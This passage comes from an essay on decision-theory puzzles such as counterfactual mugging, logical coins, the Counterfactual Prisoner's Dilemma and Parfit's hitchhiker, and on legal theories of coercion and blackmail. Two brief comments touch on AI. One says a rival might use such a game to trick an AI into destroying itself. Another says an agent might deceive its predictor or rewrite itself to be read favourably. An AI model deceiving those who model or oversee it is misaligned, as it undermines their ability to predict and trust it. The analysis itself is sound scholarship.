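which is positive if s is above about 2%. That seems easy to satisfy. But a designer who never pays can promise whatever she likes. If she raises the prize to $10 million, s needs to be only about 0.002%. An agent whose trust doesn't fall as the promises grow will pay anyone who promises enough.

The agent could look for people who have won. If Omega had played the fair game with twenty payers, the chance that none of them had won would be about one in a million. An agent that meets twenty payers who have all lost $100 should therefore keep its money. Even an updateless agent can use this evidence, because the other payers' results would have been the same if its own coin had landed heads.

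*vdt a solution to decision theory* (2025) is a joke post that proposes asking Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which option has the best "vibes". One commenter on the post defended paying Omega in the thought experiment, but advised against paying in real life because the coin will have two tails.

### Stakes that favour the designer

A designer can also be honest about everything and simply offer a bad bet. Suppose she asks for $101 after tails and would have paid $100 after heads:

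- Pay: 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $101 = −$0.50
- Refuse: $0

Paying would be right only if the agent believed that the probability of heads was above 101/201, or about 50.2%, so it can refuse without suspecting anything about how she came to ask.

One commenter used these stakes to test the idea that an agent asked for money might be a copy inside Omega's prediction. Suppose that when the coin lands heads, Omega runs two copies of the agent and tells each that it landed tails. An agent who hears "tails" could be either copy or the original, and so might put the chance of being a copy at two in three. A CDT agent that cares about the original would then value paying at ⅔ × $100 − ⅓ × $101 = $33, although the policy of paying loses an average of 50 cents a game.

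The mistake is to credit each copy with the whole prize, because Omega pays the original only once, for the agreement of both copies. If each copy is credited with $50 instead, paying is worth ⅔ × $50 − ⅓ × $101, or about −$0.33, so the agent refuses. Without this correction, a designer could make almost any bad bet look attractive by running more copies.

Bad stakes also expose a weakness in a popular argument for paying. The argument is that if Omega said it would have given you $10,000 had you been someone who would pay $100 on tails, you would wish you were a payer. A commenter on Nesov's post swapped the amounts, so that Omega would have given you $100 had you been someone who would pay $10,000. You would still wish you were a payer, since you would be $100 richer, but with a fair coin that policy loses $4,950 on average. Another commenter replied that whether to pay depends on how often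 each result comes up. If Omega asks for the $10,000 only once in a billion games and gives predicted payers $100 in all the others, being a payer costs an average of a thousandth of a cent per game and brings in almost $100. You would have the same wish in both cases, so we can't use it to decide whether to pay.

The rule "do whatever you would have committed to" can also fail if we take it as a prediction about the agent's behaviour. In another comment, Omega has noticed a quirk in the agent's nervous system that would have led it to stake $100 against $46.32 on a fair coin, if asked beforehand. Omega says the agent lost and asks for the $100. A policy of paying loses $26.84 on average, even though the agent would have agreed to the bet. One reader replied that they cared what 2 + 2 is, not what the calculator returns. Similarly, the decision to pay should depend on whether the agent would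 have had good reason to commit.

### A fair game offered only to payers

Suppose Omega first predicts who would pay, then offers Nesov's game only to those people.

| Game | Chance that a payer gets a request | Chance that a refuser gets a request | Value of paying | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 50% | $4,950 | $0 |
| Original, for predicted payers only | 50% | 0% | $4,950 | $0 |
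| Coin with a 0.5% chance of heads | 99.5% | 99.5% | −$49.50 | $0 |
| Request only after tails | 100% | 100% | −$100 | $0 |
| $101 against $100 | 50% | 50% | −$0.50 | $0 |

In the payers-only game, Omega creates the losing branch because it expects the agent to pay. An agent disposed to refuse would never be asked to pay. The same is true in Mechanical Blackmail, where it is a reason to refuse. But in the payers-only game, refusing also means giving up a 50% chance of winning $10,000. A payer should be glad that Omega chose them, even though half of those chosen will lose $100.

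In the three bad games, refusing is the better policy even though it doesn't make a request any less likely. So we can't decide whether to pay just by asking whether refusers get fewer requests. In Mechanical Blackmail, getting fewer requests was enough reason to favour refusing because the blackmailer's victims had nothing to gain from her attention.

The payers-only game doesn't require a very good predictor either. If Omega is right with probability *a*, and uses the same prediction to choose players and to award prizes, a payer's expected gain is *a* × $4,950. A refuser whom Omega mistakes for a payer has an even chance of $10,000 and loses nothing on tails, so a refuser's expected gain is (1 − *a*) × $5,000. Paying is better if *a* is above about 50.3%.

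Selecting predicted payers makes a good game more valuable to them and a bad one more costly. If the designer who plays only on tails selected them too, she would waste less time on refusers and approach payers more often. So when a stranger says "I came to you because I knew you would pay", the agent learns little about whether it should pay, and it still needs to know what would have happened on heads.

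### Why anyone would set such a problem

Someone who runs the fair game loses $4,950 on average to each payer, while someone who runs it only when the coin lands tails makes $100 from each. A payer comes out ahead on average as long as they meet fewer than 49.5 tails-only games for every fair one. But each payment gives people a reason to run tails-only games.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) make a similar point about CDT in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*. In their Adversarial Offer, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. The day before, she put $3 in each box that she predicted he wouldn't take. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, so whichever box he buys has a 25% chance of containing the money, and he loses 25 cents on average.

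A CDT agent buys anyway. It reasons that its choice can't affect what is already in the boxes, and that at least one of them must contain $3, since the seller can't have predicted that it would take both. Whatever it believes about her prediction, it must therefore give at least one box a 50% or higher chance of holding the money, so it values that box at $1.50 or more and is willing to buy it for $1. If the agent can pay 20 cents on Monday to avoid Tuesday's offer, it does, because it foresees that it would buy a box and expects to lose 25 cents by doing so.

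The seller could make a profit even if she were much less accurate than Omega. If she were right only 51% of the time, she could put $2.02 in the boxes instead of $3. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a rock-paper-scissors program that had played about 2.2 million rounds online and won 61% more often than it lost, because people's moves follow patterns. *Achilles Heels* gives a harsher example, in which Omega predicts a CDT agent's choice before each round of a game that the agent can't win, and the agent keeps playing.

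Every decision theory does badly in some problem, because one can always invent a predictor who rewards people for following a different theory. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that such a predictor doesn't make anyone voluntarily lose money when they could have walked away without a loss. They also point out that a defender of CDT might dismiss Newcomb's problem because nobody will ever face it. A problem in which the agent hands money to someone else is harder to dismiss, because that person has a reason to make sure the agent faces it.

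An agent that gave $100 to anyone with a story about a coin would be open to the same objection, but an updateless agent refuses if it knows that the coin has two tails or that the designer would have paid nothing on heads. The buyer in Adversarial Offer, by contrast, knows all the rules and still loses. To profit from an updateless agent, a designer has to find one that is wrong about the rules or the odds, and she could also profit from such an agent through ordinary bets.

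Payers are unusually easy to cheat. In an ordinary bet, a crook has to get the stake before the result is known or have some way of collecting it afterwards, whereas a payer hands it over voluntarily after losing. The designer can wait for tails and doesn't need to predict anyone, because if someone refuses, she loses only the time it took to ask.

The loss can also be much larger than $100. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* worried that someone building a rival AI might set up a situation like this to trick another AI into destroying itself.

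### Digits of pi

Later in 2009, Nesov replaced the coin with a mathematical fact. Omega announces that it has just found the 10,000th decimal digit of pi, which is 8. Because 8 is even, Omega asks for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given $10,000 to anyone it predicted would pay on an even digit. The agent can't work out the digit in its head, so it thought odd and even equally likely before Omega's announcement. People call such a digit a logical coin.

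Nesov suggested treating the digit's position as what varies, to undermine the common feeling that a coin could have landed either way but a digit of pi couldn't have been different. The 10,000th digit is 8 and the 10,001st is 5, so an agent that would pay on even digits loses $100 if Omega asks about the 10,000th and wins $10,000 if Omega asks about the 10,001st. Choosing the position is then like tossing the coin. If Omega picks it at random from a long stretch in which half the digits are even, paying is worth $4,950 on average, and we don't have to imagine a different value for pi.

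When the digit is odd, Omega still has to work out what the agent would have done if it were even. Suppose the agent is a computer program with the rule "pay if the digit is odd". If Omega ran the program unchanged on the 10,001st digit, the program would pay, even though its rule would never cost it anything, because Omega asks for money only when the digit is even. Nesov's Omega instead replaces the part of the program that computes whether the digit is odd with the answer "even", runs the rest, and finds that the program refuses.

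One reader asked whether Nesov would also pay if the question were whether zero is even, and how Omega could work out what an agent would do if zero were odd. Nesov thought the same method would apply in principle but would be much harder, since so much of an agent's knowledge depends on zero being even. The reader thought there was no objective answer, and that the result would depend on how someone had programmed Omega.

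### Paying after working out the digit

In *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012), Slepnev considered an agent that can calculate the digit by the time it has to pay. Suppose an AI must write a program that will play the game with the millionth digit of pi. The AI can't compute the digit, but the program will be able to, and the AI will keep the program's winnings and bear its losses. The AI only has to decide whether the program should pay. Slepnev pointed out that this amounts to choosing whether to take a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. If the AI considers the two equally likely, it takes the bet and writes a program that pays.

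If the digit turns out to be even, the program pays anyway, even if by then it finds the digit's evenness as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4. Any AI willing to bet on digits therefore seems to need a "logical prior", a set of probabilities for mathematical statements that it keeps using even after it has proved some of them false. Slepnev found this startling because it would mean accepting bargains that help copies of oneself in worlds where 2 + 2 = 5.

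*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) describes the same conflict with two agents. A "stupid" agent that can't calculate the digit should pay, and a "smart" one that finds the digit as obvious as 1 = 1 should refuse. But if the stupid agent had to write a smart agent, it would write one that pays.

*Doubts about Updatelessness* questions whether paying in these cases has much to do with caring about impossible worlds. It describes an agent good enough at mathematics to know the digit before the game starts. The agent can adopt a policy of paying only if Omega reports a digit that contradicts its own calculation. If the true digit is the winning one, Omega imagines telling the agent that it is the losing one, sees that the agent would pay, and hands over the prize. If the digit really is the losing one, Omega's report matches the agent's calculation, so the agent keeps its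 money.

Omega could respond by imagining that the agent's calculation had also come out differently. But a sophisticated agent might calculate the digit in many ways, some hard to recognise, and Omega would have to alter them all. Two agents that behave identically in the real world might get different prizes because Omega altered all of one agent's calculations but missed some of the other's. The post calls this an unfair problem and concludes that an agent in such a game is mostly trying to control the computation that the predictor runs.

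A reader replied with a version in which Omega doesn't have to edit the agent's thoughts. At the start nobody can calculate the digit, and later everybody can. While the digit is unknown, Omega estimates the probability that the agent will pay $1 if it turns out to be odd. Later, if the digit is even, Omega pays the agent $10 with that probability. If it is odd, the agent can pay $1 or refuse. By the odds everyone held at the start, an agent that Omega correctly expects to pay gains $4.50 on average, and one it correctly expects to refuse gains nothing. Slepnev's puzzle remains, because the agent pays when it can already prove that the digit was always odd.

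### Who picked the digit?

The decimal digits of pi begin 14159265358, of which the second, sixth, seventh and eleventh are even. A designer who knows this could ask about those four positions, one after another, and collect $400 from an agent that can't calculate them and always pays. She could do the same with even digits much further along, such as the 10,000th, if she looked them up first.

The agent may be right to give each digit of pi an even chance of being odd, but it is wrong to assume that this also holds for the digits the designer asks about. If she chooses only even digits, she never has to pay. The other designer did the same thing with coin tosses when she ignored every head. Nobody's policy can change a digit of pi, so its value is exogenous, but that doesn't protect the agent from someone who can choose which digit to ask about.

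A reader raised this objection to Nesov, saying that Omega could look up the digit beforehand and so reliably extract money. Nesov answered that Omega isn't trying to win, and that its decision to run the game doesn't depend on the digit. The argument from the position of the digit relies on that independence, because choosing a position is like tossing a fair coin only if the person choosing ignores which digit is there. Slepnev's AI has the same problem, since a program that pays is certain to lose $100 if whoever set up the game chose a digit they knew was even.

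Several readers of Slepnev's post discussed how to rule this out, and one proposed that Omega toss a coin to decide whether odd or even wins. Omega could then know every digit of pi and still be unable to rig the game, provided it tossed only once. This makes the game safe for payers, but partly by avoiding Slepnev's question. The coin could have landed the other way, so the agent had an ordinary chance of winning and doesn't have to care about a world in which pi is different.

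The digit could also be chosen for a reason plainly unrelated to its value. A commenter offered a reward if the 10¹⁰th digit of pi was 0, 2 or 5, saying they had picked the numbers because people have ten fingers, and had chosen to reward instead of punish because "e" is the fifth letter of the alphabet. Their opponent replied that if this was true and could be checked, they would assign the reward a probability of 0.3. At Nesov's stakes, paying would then be worth 0.3 × $10,000 − 0.7 × $100 = $2,930. The opponent added that nobody could keep extracting money from them in a game whose randomness they could verify, so they would keep paying even when the digit had become as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4.

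In 2025, a commenter on *vdt a solution to decision theory* thought an agent should obviously pay on a logical coin. In their example, Omega promises $10¹⁰⁰ if a certain digit of pi is even and the agent would have paid $1 if it were odd. Omega then looks up the digit and finds a 5. The commenter argued that the agent should use everything it knows up to when Omega reads out the digit, and then pay. But they assumed that the agent knows the digit was "not adversarially selected", and had Omega stress that it had never looked the digit up before.

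Others in the exchange were less sure. One asked for a procedure for working out what an arbitrary mind would do if a digit were different, and suggested trying it on GPT-2, an early language model. They said that without a single natural procedure, the right choice depends on how Omega works this out, and an agent might do well to trick Omega or to rewrite itself so that Omega can read it correctly. Another thought that an agent which doesn't yet know the digit should commit to paying if its probability for the fact in question is between 1% and 99%. The lower figure is roughly the 0.99% that applies to a biased coin. The upper figure matters only if the agent doesn't know in advance which result will win. This commenter thought that an agent which already knew the digit could consistently pay or refuse, depending on what it cared about.

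The assumption about how Omega chose the digit is especially important when the prize is $10¹⁰⁰ and the price is $1. Even if the agent thinks the digit was probably rigged, paying has the higher expected value as long as the agent gives a one in a trillion chance to an honest choice and a real prize. A designer who has looked up the digit can therefore take the agent's money by promising more than there is in the world.

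## A fair coin with a punishment in place of a prize

A predictor could toss a fair coin, as Omega does, but punish people who would refuse to pay instead of rewarding people who would pay. In a constructed example, the punishing game, the predictor asks the agent for $100 if the coin lands tails. If it lands heads, the predictor destroys $10,000 of the agent's money unless it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Its predictions are perfect, and the agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed tails.

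Once the game is on, the two policies are worth:

- Pay: 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $0 = −$50
- Refuse: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × (−$10,000) = −$5,000

Paying is better by $4,950 on average, the same as in Nesov's game. The two games are identical on tails. On heads, both policies do $10,000 worse in the punishing game, where a payer gets nothing instead of $10,000 and a refuser loses $10,000 instead of getting nothing. This lowers both averages by $5,000 and leaves the gap between them unchanged.

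| | Pay | Refuse | Gap | No game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nesov's game | $4,950 | $0 | $4,950 | $0 |
| Punishing game | −$50 | −$5,000 | $4,950 | $0 |

Any result that depends only on the gap is therefore the same in both games. With a fair coin, paying is the better policy if the predictor's accuracy is above 50.5%. If the predictor is perfect but the coin is biased, paying is better when the probability of heads is above about 0.99%. CDT and EDT agents who have heard "tails" refuse in both games, and an updateless agent pays in both.

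The gap is the same in money but may differ in value to the agent. Someone with $20,000 who values money by its logarithm would mind losing $10,000 about 1.7 times as much as they would enjoy gaining it, so they have more reason to pay in the punishing game than in Nesov's.

### What the agent would have had otherwise

The games differ only in how they compare with the agent's outside option, which is worth $0. On average, a payer is $4,950 better off for having met Omega and $50 worse off for having met the punisher.

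We can't always find this difference by looking at how people end up. Suppose half of all years in a valley are dry. In wet years, a river board asks each farm for $100 towards flood repairs. In dry years, it sends water worth $10,000 to each farm it predicts would have paid in a wet year. If the water comes through a canal that the board dug, the farms would have had none without the board, so they are playing Nesov's game. If the river always ran past the farms and the board dammed it, they are playing the punishing game. Each farm, whether it would pay or refuse, has the same harvest and bank balance in both cases.

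People can also disagree about what the farms would otherwise have had. The lecture handout *Coercion* (2026) contrasts two views of what makes a proposal a threat. Robert Nozick counted a proposal as a threat if it made the consequences of an action worse than they would ordinarily have been. Harry Frankfurt objected that this baseline is often unstable. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, but he is only making them a poorer offer. The same question would arise if the board had given away its canal water for years and then started asking for $100. If the outside option is what the farms would have had without the board, they are still playing Nesov's game, even if they have become used to free water.

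Both policies leave a farmer below the dam worse off than if the board had never existed. That fits Nesov's description of blackmail, in which both of the victim's options are worse than the default. But if the board covers the whole valley whatever the farmers are like, each should still adopt the policy of paying.

### The coin and the decision to play

The agent's policy can't affect how the coin lands, but it may affect whether there is a game at all. Let g₁ be the probability that the predictor holds the punishing game with a payer, and g₀ the probability that it holds the game with a refuser. Judged from before the predictor decides, the policies are worth:

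- Pay: −$50 × g₁
- Refuse: −$5,000 × g₀

Refusing is better when g₀/g₁ is below 0.01. This is the p₀/p₁ rule from the blackmail cases, except that a payer's average loss per game replaces the demand, and a refuser's average loss per game replaces the harm.

| Whom the predictor plays with | g₁ | g₀ | Pay | Refuse | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1 | 1 | −$50 | −$5,000 | Pay |
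| All payers and 1 refuser in 20 | 1 | 0.05 | −$50 | −$250 | Pay |
| All payers and 1 refuser in 200 | 1 | 0.005 | −$50 | −$25 | Refuse |
| Payers only | 1 | 0 | −$50 | $0 | Refuse |

The coin is fair in every row, so its fairness doesn't settle whether to pay. Nobody could have influenced the toss, but the agent also needs to know whether the predictor would have tossed a coin for a refuser. The coin's odds affect how selective the predictor has to be to make refusing better. If heads came up one time in ten, a game would cost a payer $90 on average and a refuser $1,000, so refusing would be better whenever g₀/g₁ was below 0.09.

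In Nesov's game, paying is worth $4,950 × g₁ and refusing is worth nothing, so a payer has no reason to mind if Omega offers the game only to payers. If Omega becomes more likely to play with payers, so that g₁ rises by 0.1, a payer gains $495 on average. The same rise in the punishing game costs a payer $5.

The figures for refusers depend on the predictor recognising them after the game has begun. If it used a single forecast both to choose players and to decide whom to punish, it would never punish anyone, because it would play only with agents it expected to pay and would spare those agents on heads. A refuser it had mistaken for a payer would keep the $100 on tails and lose nothing on heads, so refusing would be the better policy however inaccurate the forecast was. To penalise refusing, the predictor must sometimes play with agents it will later recognise as refusers, perhaps because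 it chooses players on a rough first impression and studies them properly afterwards.

The predictor would have reason to choose carefully whom it plays with if punishing people were expensive. In Stuart Armstrong's *Extortion and trade negotiations*, the extorter either leaves things as they are or makes a threat, the victim surrenders or resists, and the extorter then decides whether to carry out the threat. This is extortion only if the victim's surrender is the extorter's best outcome and leaves the victim worse off than if there had been no threat. Carrying out the threat must also leave the extorter worse off than never having made it. Suppose that destroying $10,000 of an agent's money also costs the predictor $10,000, and that the predictor keeps any payments. It then makes an average of $50 per game with a payer and loses an average of $5,000 per game with a refuser, so it should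 play only if it is more than 99% sure that the agent would pay.

A CDT agent refuses to pay in the punishing game because the predictor punishes only on heads and asks for money only after tails, when paying can't prevent the punishment. The agent does pay in Mechanical Blackmail, because paying after the letter arrives can still prevent the harm. In the punishing game, the predictor can collect only from agents that still give weight to heads after seeing tails, such as updateless ones. But even an updateless agent will refuse if it judges its policy from before the predictor chose its players and the predictor is selective enough.

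If the CDT agent could bind itself, its choice would depend on when it heard about the game. If it heard once the game was on, but before the prediction and the toss, it would bind itself to pay, because paying would lose it $50 on average and refusing would lose it $5,000. If it heard earlier, while a selective predictor was still choosing players, it would bind itself to refuse.

### A request on heads as well as tails

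The variant of Nesov's game in which Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands is called the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma. Chris Leong and Vladimir Slepnev thought of it independently, and Leong (2019) described it in *The Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*. After either result, Omega pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on the other result. There are four policies:

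| Policy | Result if heads | Result if tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Pay only on tails | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Being willing to pay on one result adds $4,950 on average, as in Nesov's game, so the new game amounts to two counterfactual muggings at once. It resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Refusing on heads saves the agent $100 if we hold fixed what it would have done on tails, and vice versa. An agent that reasons this way on both results gets nothing.

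Leong concluded that we should evaluate policies rather than individual acts. In the comments, Leong stated the opposing principle that any fact an agent knows before it decides must hold in every alternative it considers. An agent that has seen heads would then ignore what happens on tails. The principle seems to justify refusing Omega in Nesov's game, where a refuser who has seen tails keeps $100. But in the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma, a refuser ends up with less money than a payer whichever way the coin lands.

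A commenter replied that this game, unlike Nesov's, gives even a selfish agent a reason to pay if its choices on heads and tails are linked, like the choices of two exact copies playing a prisoner's dilemma against each other. Such an agent could pay in Leong's game and refuse in Nesov's without contradiction.

Leong later accepted this objection and suggested breaking the symmetry by having Omega ask for $200 on tails, so that an agent willing to pay $100 on heads might not pay on tails. The change doesn't help much, because most agents willing to pay $100 in such a game would also pay $200. Even a weak link between the two choices is enough. With the original stakes, an EDT agent pays if it thinks its choices on heads and tails are more than 50.5% likely to match.

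The same issue came up in the comments on *Applying the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma to Logical Uncertainty* (Leong 2020), which replaces the coin with a digit of pi. Omega predicts how the agent would respond if told that the digit was odd and if told that it was even, although one of these is impossible. An agent that would pay in both cases again gets $9,900. A commenter pointed out that an EDT agent can earn this too, and that someone who pays because paying is better "even in this branch" hasn't been persuaded to care about other branches. The Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma is therefore a good argument against treating one's choices on heads and tails as unconnected, but a weaker argument for paying in Nesov's game.

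Another commenter looked for a middle position that would give some weight to branches that didn't happen, but less than to the actual one. At Nesov's stakes, an agent should pay after tails if it cares about a dollar on heads more than 1% as much as a dollar it actually has. The threshold is the same in the punishing game.

### One dollar against a million

*The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* (Leong 2026) replaces the prize with a punishment and changes the stakes. Omega tosses a coin, predicts what the agent would have done if the coin had landed the other way, and seals the prediction in an envelope. It then tells the agent the result and the rules, and asks for $1. Once the agent has decided, Omega opens the envelope. If Omega predicted that the agent would have refused, it does $1,000,000 of damage to the agent.

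Whichever way the coin lands, an agent that always pays loses $1 and one that always refuses loses $1,000,000. A CDT agent refuses, because the prediction is already in the envelope and paying would only cost it another dollar. An EDT agent pays if it thinks its two choices are even slightly more likely than not to match.

One reader insisted on refusing, arguing that "every route to me getting punished goes through my non-existent alter." Another answered that Omega's prediction about this other self is a fact about the actual world, and that Omega would correctly predict a refusal and inflict the punishment. In the punishing game, a refuser who hears "tails" is safe because the punishment comes only after heads, but in Leong's refined version a refuser isn't safe after either result.

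Leong's target was "consequentialism" in a technical sense, the view that a choice should depend only on what is still possible when you make it. Ihor Kendiukhov discusses this view in *On The Independence Axiom*, the post that prompted the new version. In 1988 Peter Hammond showed that agents who accept consequentialism and always follow through on their plans must obey the independence axiom. According to this axiom, if you prefer one gamble to another, you should still prefer it when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third gamble.

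Kendiukhov proposes giving up independence, and argues that an agent can do so without becoming exploitable if it also gives up consequentialism and sticks to its plans. But an agent can pay Omega $1 without giving up independence. It can score each policy by its expected payoff, which respects independence, and then follow the better policy for the sake of a branch it knows didn't happen. Leong's case therefore challenges consequentialism but gives us no reason to abandon expected value. In the comments, Kendiukhov similarly separated the question of how to value a gamble from the question of which gamble an act brings about.

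### Bribe or extortion

A commenter noticed that the refined version, besides changing the stakes, replaces Omega's bribe with extortion. The commenter attributed to Yudkowsky the view that people should accept bribes and refuse extortion, because going along with either encourages more of it. On that view, an agent could pay in the original Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma and refuse in the refined one.

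Leong called this a good point and replied by assuming that nobody will ever know what the agent did, that the agent can't "disincentivise the actor", and that the actor will never do anything like this again.

If the game is secret and never repeated, the agent can't gain a reputation for refusing, but this doesn't determine g₀ or g₁. Mechanical Blackmail can also be secret and happen only once, and an FDT agent still refuses because the blackmailer consulted a prediction before she started her program. Omega might likewise have decided to hold its only game because it predicted that the agent would pay. Leong's list of steps starts with the coin toss, so it omits Omega's decision to play.

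If the assumption that the agent can't deter Omega covers deterrence by prediction as well as by example, then g₀ equals g₁. With both equal to g, always paying costs g × $1 and always refusing costs g × $1,000,000, so the agent should pay. Omega is then like the blackmailer who threatens payers and refusers alike. But if the assumption means only that nothing the agent does after the toss can call off the game, g₀ may still be much lower than g₁.

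Without the assumption, refusing is the better policy only if g₀/g₁ is below one in a million. Few real extortionists could be that selective, but Omega is a perfect predictor and could easily play only with payers. A payer would then lose $1 for certain, and a refuser would lose nothing.

A commenter on *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* suggested testing for blackmail by asking what the other party would do if it didn't think the agent responded to incentives. An Omega that satisfies the strong reading of Leong's assumption would hold the game anyway, so by this test it isn't blackmailing the agent, even though it threatens a million dollars of damage. An Omega that plays only because it expects to be paid is blackmailing the agent by the same test, even though it says the same words and uses the same coin.

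Leong is entitled to set deterrence aside, since the refined version is meant to test whether an agent should ignore the result that didn't happen. But the assumption removes the commenter's reason for refusing, so the case can't show that the agent should pay an Omega that chooses its victims. The original version avoids this problem. An agent has no reason to deter Omega from playing, since always paying is worth $9,900 × g₁ and never paying is worth $0.

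## Rescue for a fee: a danger found and a danger made

The commenter who contrasted Omega's bribe with extortion assumed that we can tell the two apart. This is harder when someone charges for a rescue, because the same request can come from a person who found the victim in danger or from one who put him there.

The best-known rescue case in decision theory, Parfit's hitchhiker, comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A traveller's car breaks down in the desert. The only other driver for miles will take him to town if he pays her when they arrive. She can't make him pay once he is there, but she can tell perfectly whether he will, and she leaves him behind if he won't. Suppose that the fare is $1,000 and that he values his life at $1,000,000. Compared with an uneventful journey, the two policies are worth:

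- Pay: −$1,000
- Refuse: −$1,000,000

The car breaks down whatever his policy is, so the policy affects only how much the breakdown costs him. If no driver came, he would be stranded, which also costs $1,000,000. A payer is therefore $999,000 better off for having met her, and a refuser is no worse off. If she is right about payers and refusers equally often, paying is the better policy as long as her accuracy is above about 50.03%.

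A CDT agent dies in this desert unless he can commit himself at the roadside to paying. Once he reached town, paying would only lose him $1,000, so he would refuse. The driver can tell, so she leaves him behind. An EDT agent would also be left behind, because once in town he would already know that he was safe and would refuse too. The driver takes an FDT or updateless agent because he would pay.

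### A driver who strands her passengers

A second driver waits at the last petrol station before the desert. She predicts perfectly who would pay for a rescue, drains their tanks, and leaves everyone else alone. Then she follows her victims into the desert and offers them a ride for $1,000.

- Pay: −$1,000
- Refuse: $0

These are the payoffs of Mechanical Blackmail. In both cases the traveller is at the roadside with an empty tank, hears the same offer and will die if nobody takes him to town. But in this case his outside option is an uneventful journey, and he is in danger because he is a payer.

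The two drivers also suit different decision theories, depending on when they collect the fare:

| | CDT agent | FDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Breakdown, fare on arrival | −$1,000,000 | −$1,000 |
| Breakdown, fare in advance | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| Drained tank, fare on arrival | $0 | $0 |
| Drained tank, fare in advance | −$1,000 | $0 |

In Parfit's desert, the CDT agent dies because the driver who finds him stranded foresees that he won't pay on arrival. The same prediction protects him from a driver who strands people and collects on arrival, since she would gain nothing by stranding him. If she collects in advance, he will pay to save his life, so she drains his tank. The FDT agent pays the driver who finds him stranded and refuses the one who strands people, whenever the fare is due.

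The same limit on mistakes applies as in Mechanical Blackmail, so refusing the second driver is better only if she strands fewer than one refuser in 1,000.

The traveller may not know which driver he has met. Let b be the chance that his car breaks down and an honest driver finds him, and s the chance that a driver who strands payers is waiting at the petrol station. If he can't tell the two situations apart, he needs one policy for both:

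- Pay: −$1,000 × (b + s)
- Refuse: −$1,000,000 × b

Paying is better unless s is more than 999 times b, so it is still the better policy for a traveller who is 99% sure that the woman offering him a ride drained his tank. A driver who drains tanks profits from the existence of honest drivers, because without genuine breakdowns nobody would have a reason to adopt a policy of paying. A traveller who could check his tank for tampering would do better, since he could pay only after a genuine breakdown.

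### Threats and warnings

Lawyers have to draw a similar line when someone makes an agreement under pressure, since courts sometimes refuse to enforce it even though the threatened act was lawful. Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, proposes a single test. A threat is contrived if the person making it would not have carried out the threatened act had no threat been possible. If they would have done it anyway, the threat is an uncontrived warning, which gives both sides a chance to agree on something they prefer.

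If Parfit's driver would have driven past a traveller she couldn't charge, her offer comes with a warning. The second driver would have had no reason to drain anyone's tank if she couldn't charge for the rescue. Draining a tank is a crime anyway, so a court wouldn't need Elhauge's test to deal with her. But Elhauge also discusses a seller who leads a buyer to expect the market price, waits until the buyer has given up other options, and then demands more. He considers the seller's threat not to sell contrived, because the seller would have sold at the market price without the chance to make that threat.

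His example of contractual duress is a 1902 case about fishermen who had agreed to sail from San Francisco to Alaska and work the season for $50 each plus two cents a salmon. Once there, they threatened to stop work unless the company raised the $50 to $100. The company had put $150,000 into a cannery and couldn't find other fishermen before the short season ended, so it agreed. The fishermen blamed defective nets, but the court found that they had no valid cause to stop work and refused to enforce the raise. On those findings the threat was contrived, because by stopping work the fishermen would have lost their wages, had to pay for the voyage home and risked a claim for damages.

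Suppose instead that another firm in Alaska had offered the fishermen $90. They would have left if they couldn't renegotiate, and the company would have had no fishermen. A raise to $100 would have left both sides better off, so Elhauge would enforce it. He argues that enforcing contrived threats would eventually hurt fishermen too, because companies that expected such threats would offer lower pay and build fewer canneries.

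Elhauge gives five reasons why a contrived threat can be credible even though carrying it out leaves the threatener worse off than if she had never made it. She can carry it out in stages, for example by withholding work one day at a time. Each day hurts the victim, who is likely to give in soon, so the threatener gains by holding out a little longer. She may also want a reputation that makes her next threat more effective, or feel that she would lose face by backing down. She may have prepared for a refusal, perhaps by taking on so much debt that she could never pay damages for breaking the contract. Finally, a small chance of a terrible harm may be enough. If the traveller thinks there is only a 1% chance that the driver would really abandon him, refusing a $1,000 fare in advance still costs him $10,000 on average.

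The law professors Oren Bar-Gill and Omri Ben-Shahar had proposed enforcing any agreement that resulted from a credible threat. They start from the victim's position after the threat, when refusing would bring on the harm, whereas Elhauge starts from a world in which nobody could make the threat. Schwarz and his opponents disagree in much the same way about the blackmailer's letter.

Elhauge adds that a threat's credibility can depend on what the courts do. Suppose someone would carry out a threat at a loss only because the resulting reputation would win her better agreements later. Her threat is credible if courts enforce those agreements and not credible if they don't. Either rule is therefore right by the credibility test once courts have adopted it, so a court can't use the test to choose between them.

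Blackmail can be of either kind. Collecting and documenting a secret takes work, and Elhauge argues that someone with little to gain from publishing it wouldn't bother if she couldn't demand money. Her threat is contrived, and forbidding blackmail keeps the secret safe without a payment. An investigative reporter who would otherwise print the story is giving a warning. The reporter and the subject may both prefer a payment to publication, but the public then loses the information. If the secret is a crime, the public's interest outweighs theirs. The law can therefore condemn all blackmail about crimes, to protect the victim when the threat is contrived and the public when it is a warning.

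However, a victim should sometimes pay even when the threat is contrived. The blackmailer who threatens payers and refusers alike would not have written her program if she couldn't ask for money, so her threat is contrived, but paying her is still the better policy for each victim. A court can make threats unprofitable by refusing to enforce a whole class of agreements, but a single victim can't do that by refusing to pay.

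### Who kept the victim from something better?

Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, approached the problem through an old dispute about whether employers coerce workers who must take a bad job or starve. He was answering Robert Nozick, who in "Coercion" (1969) compared a proposal with what would normally have happened or with what morality required.

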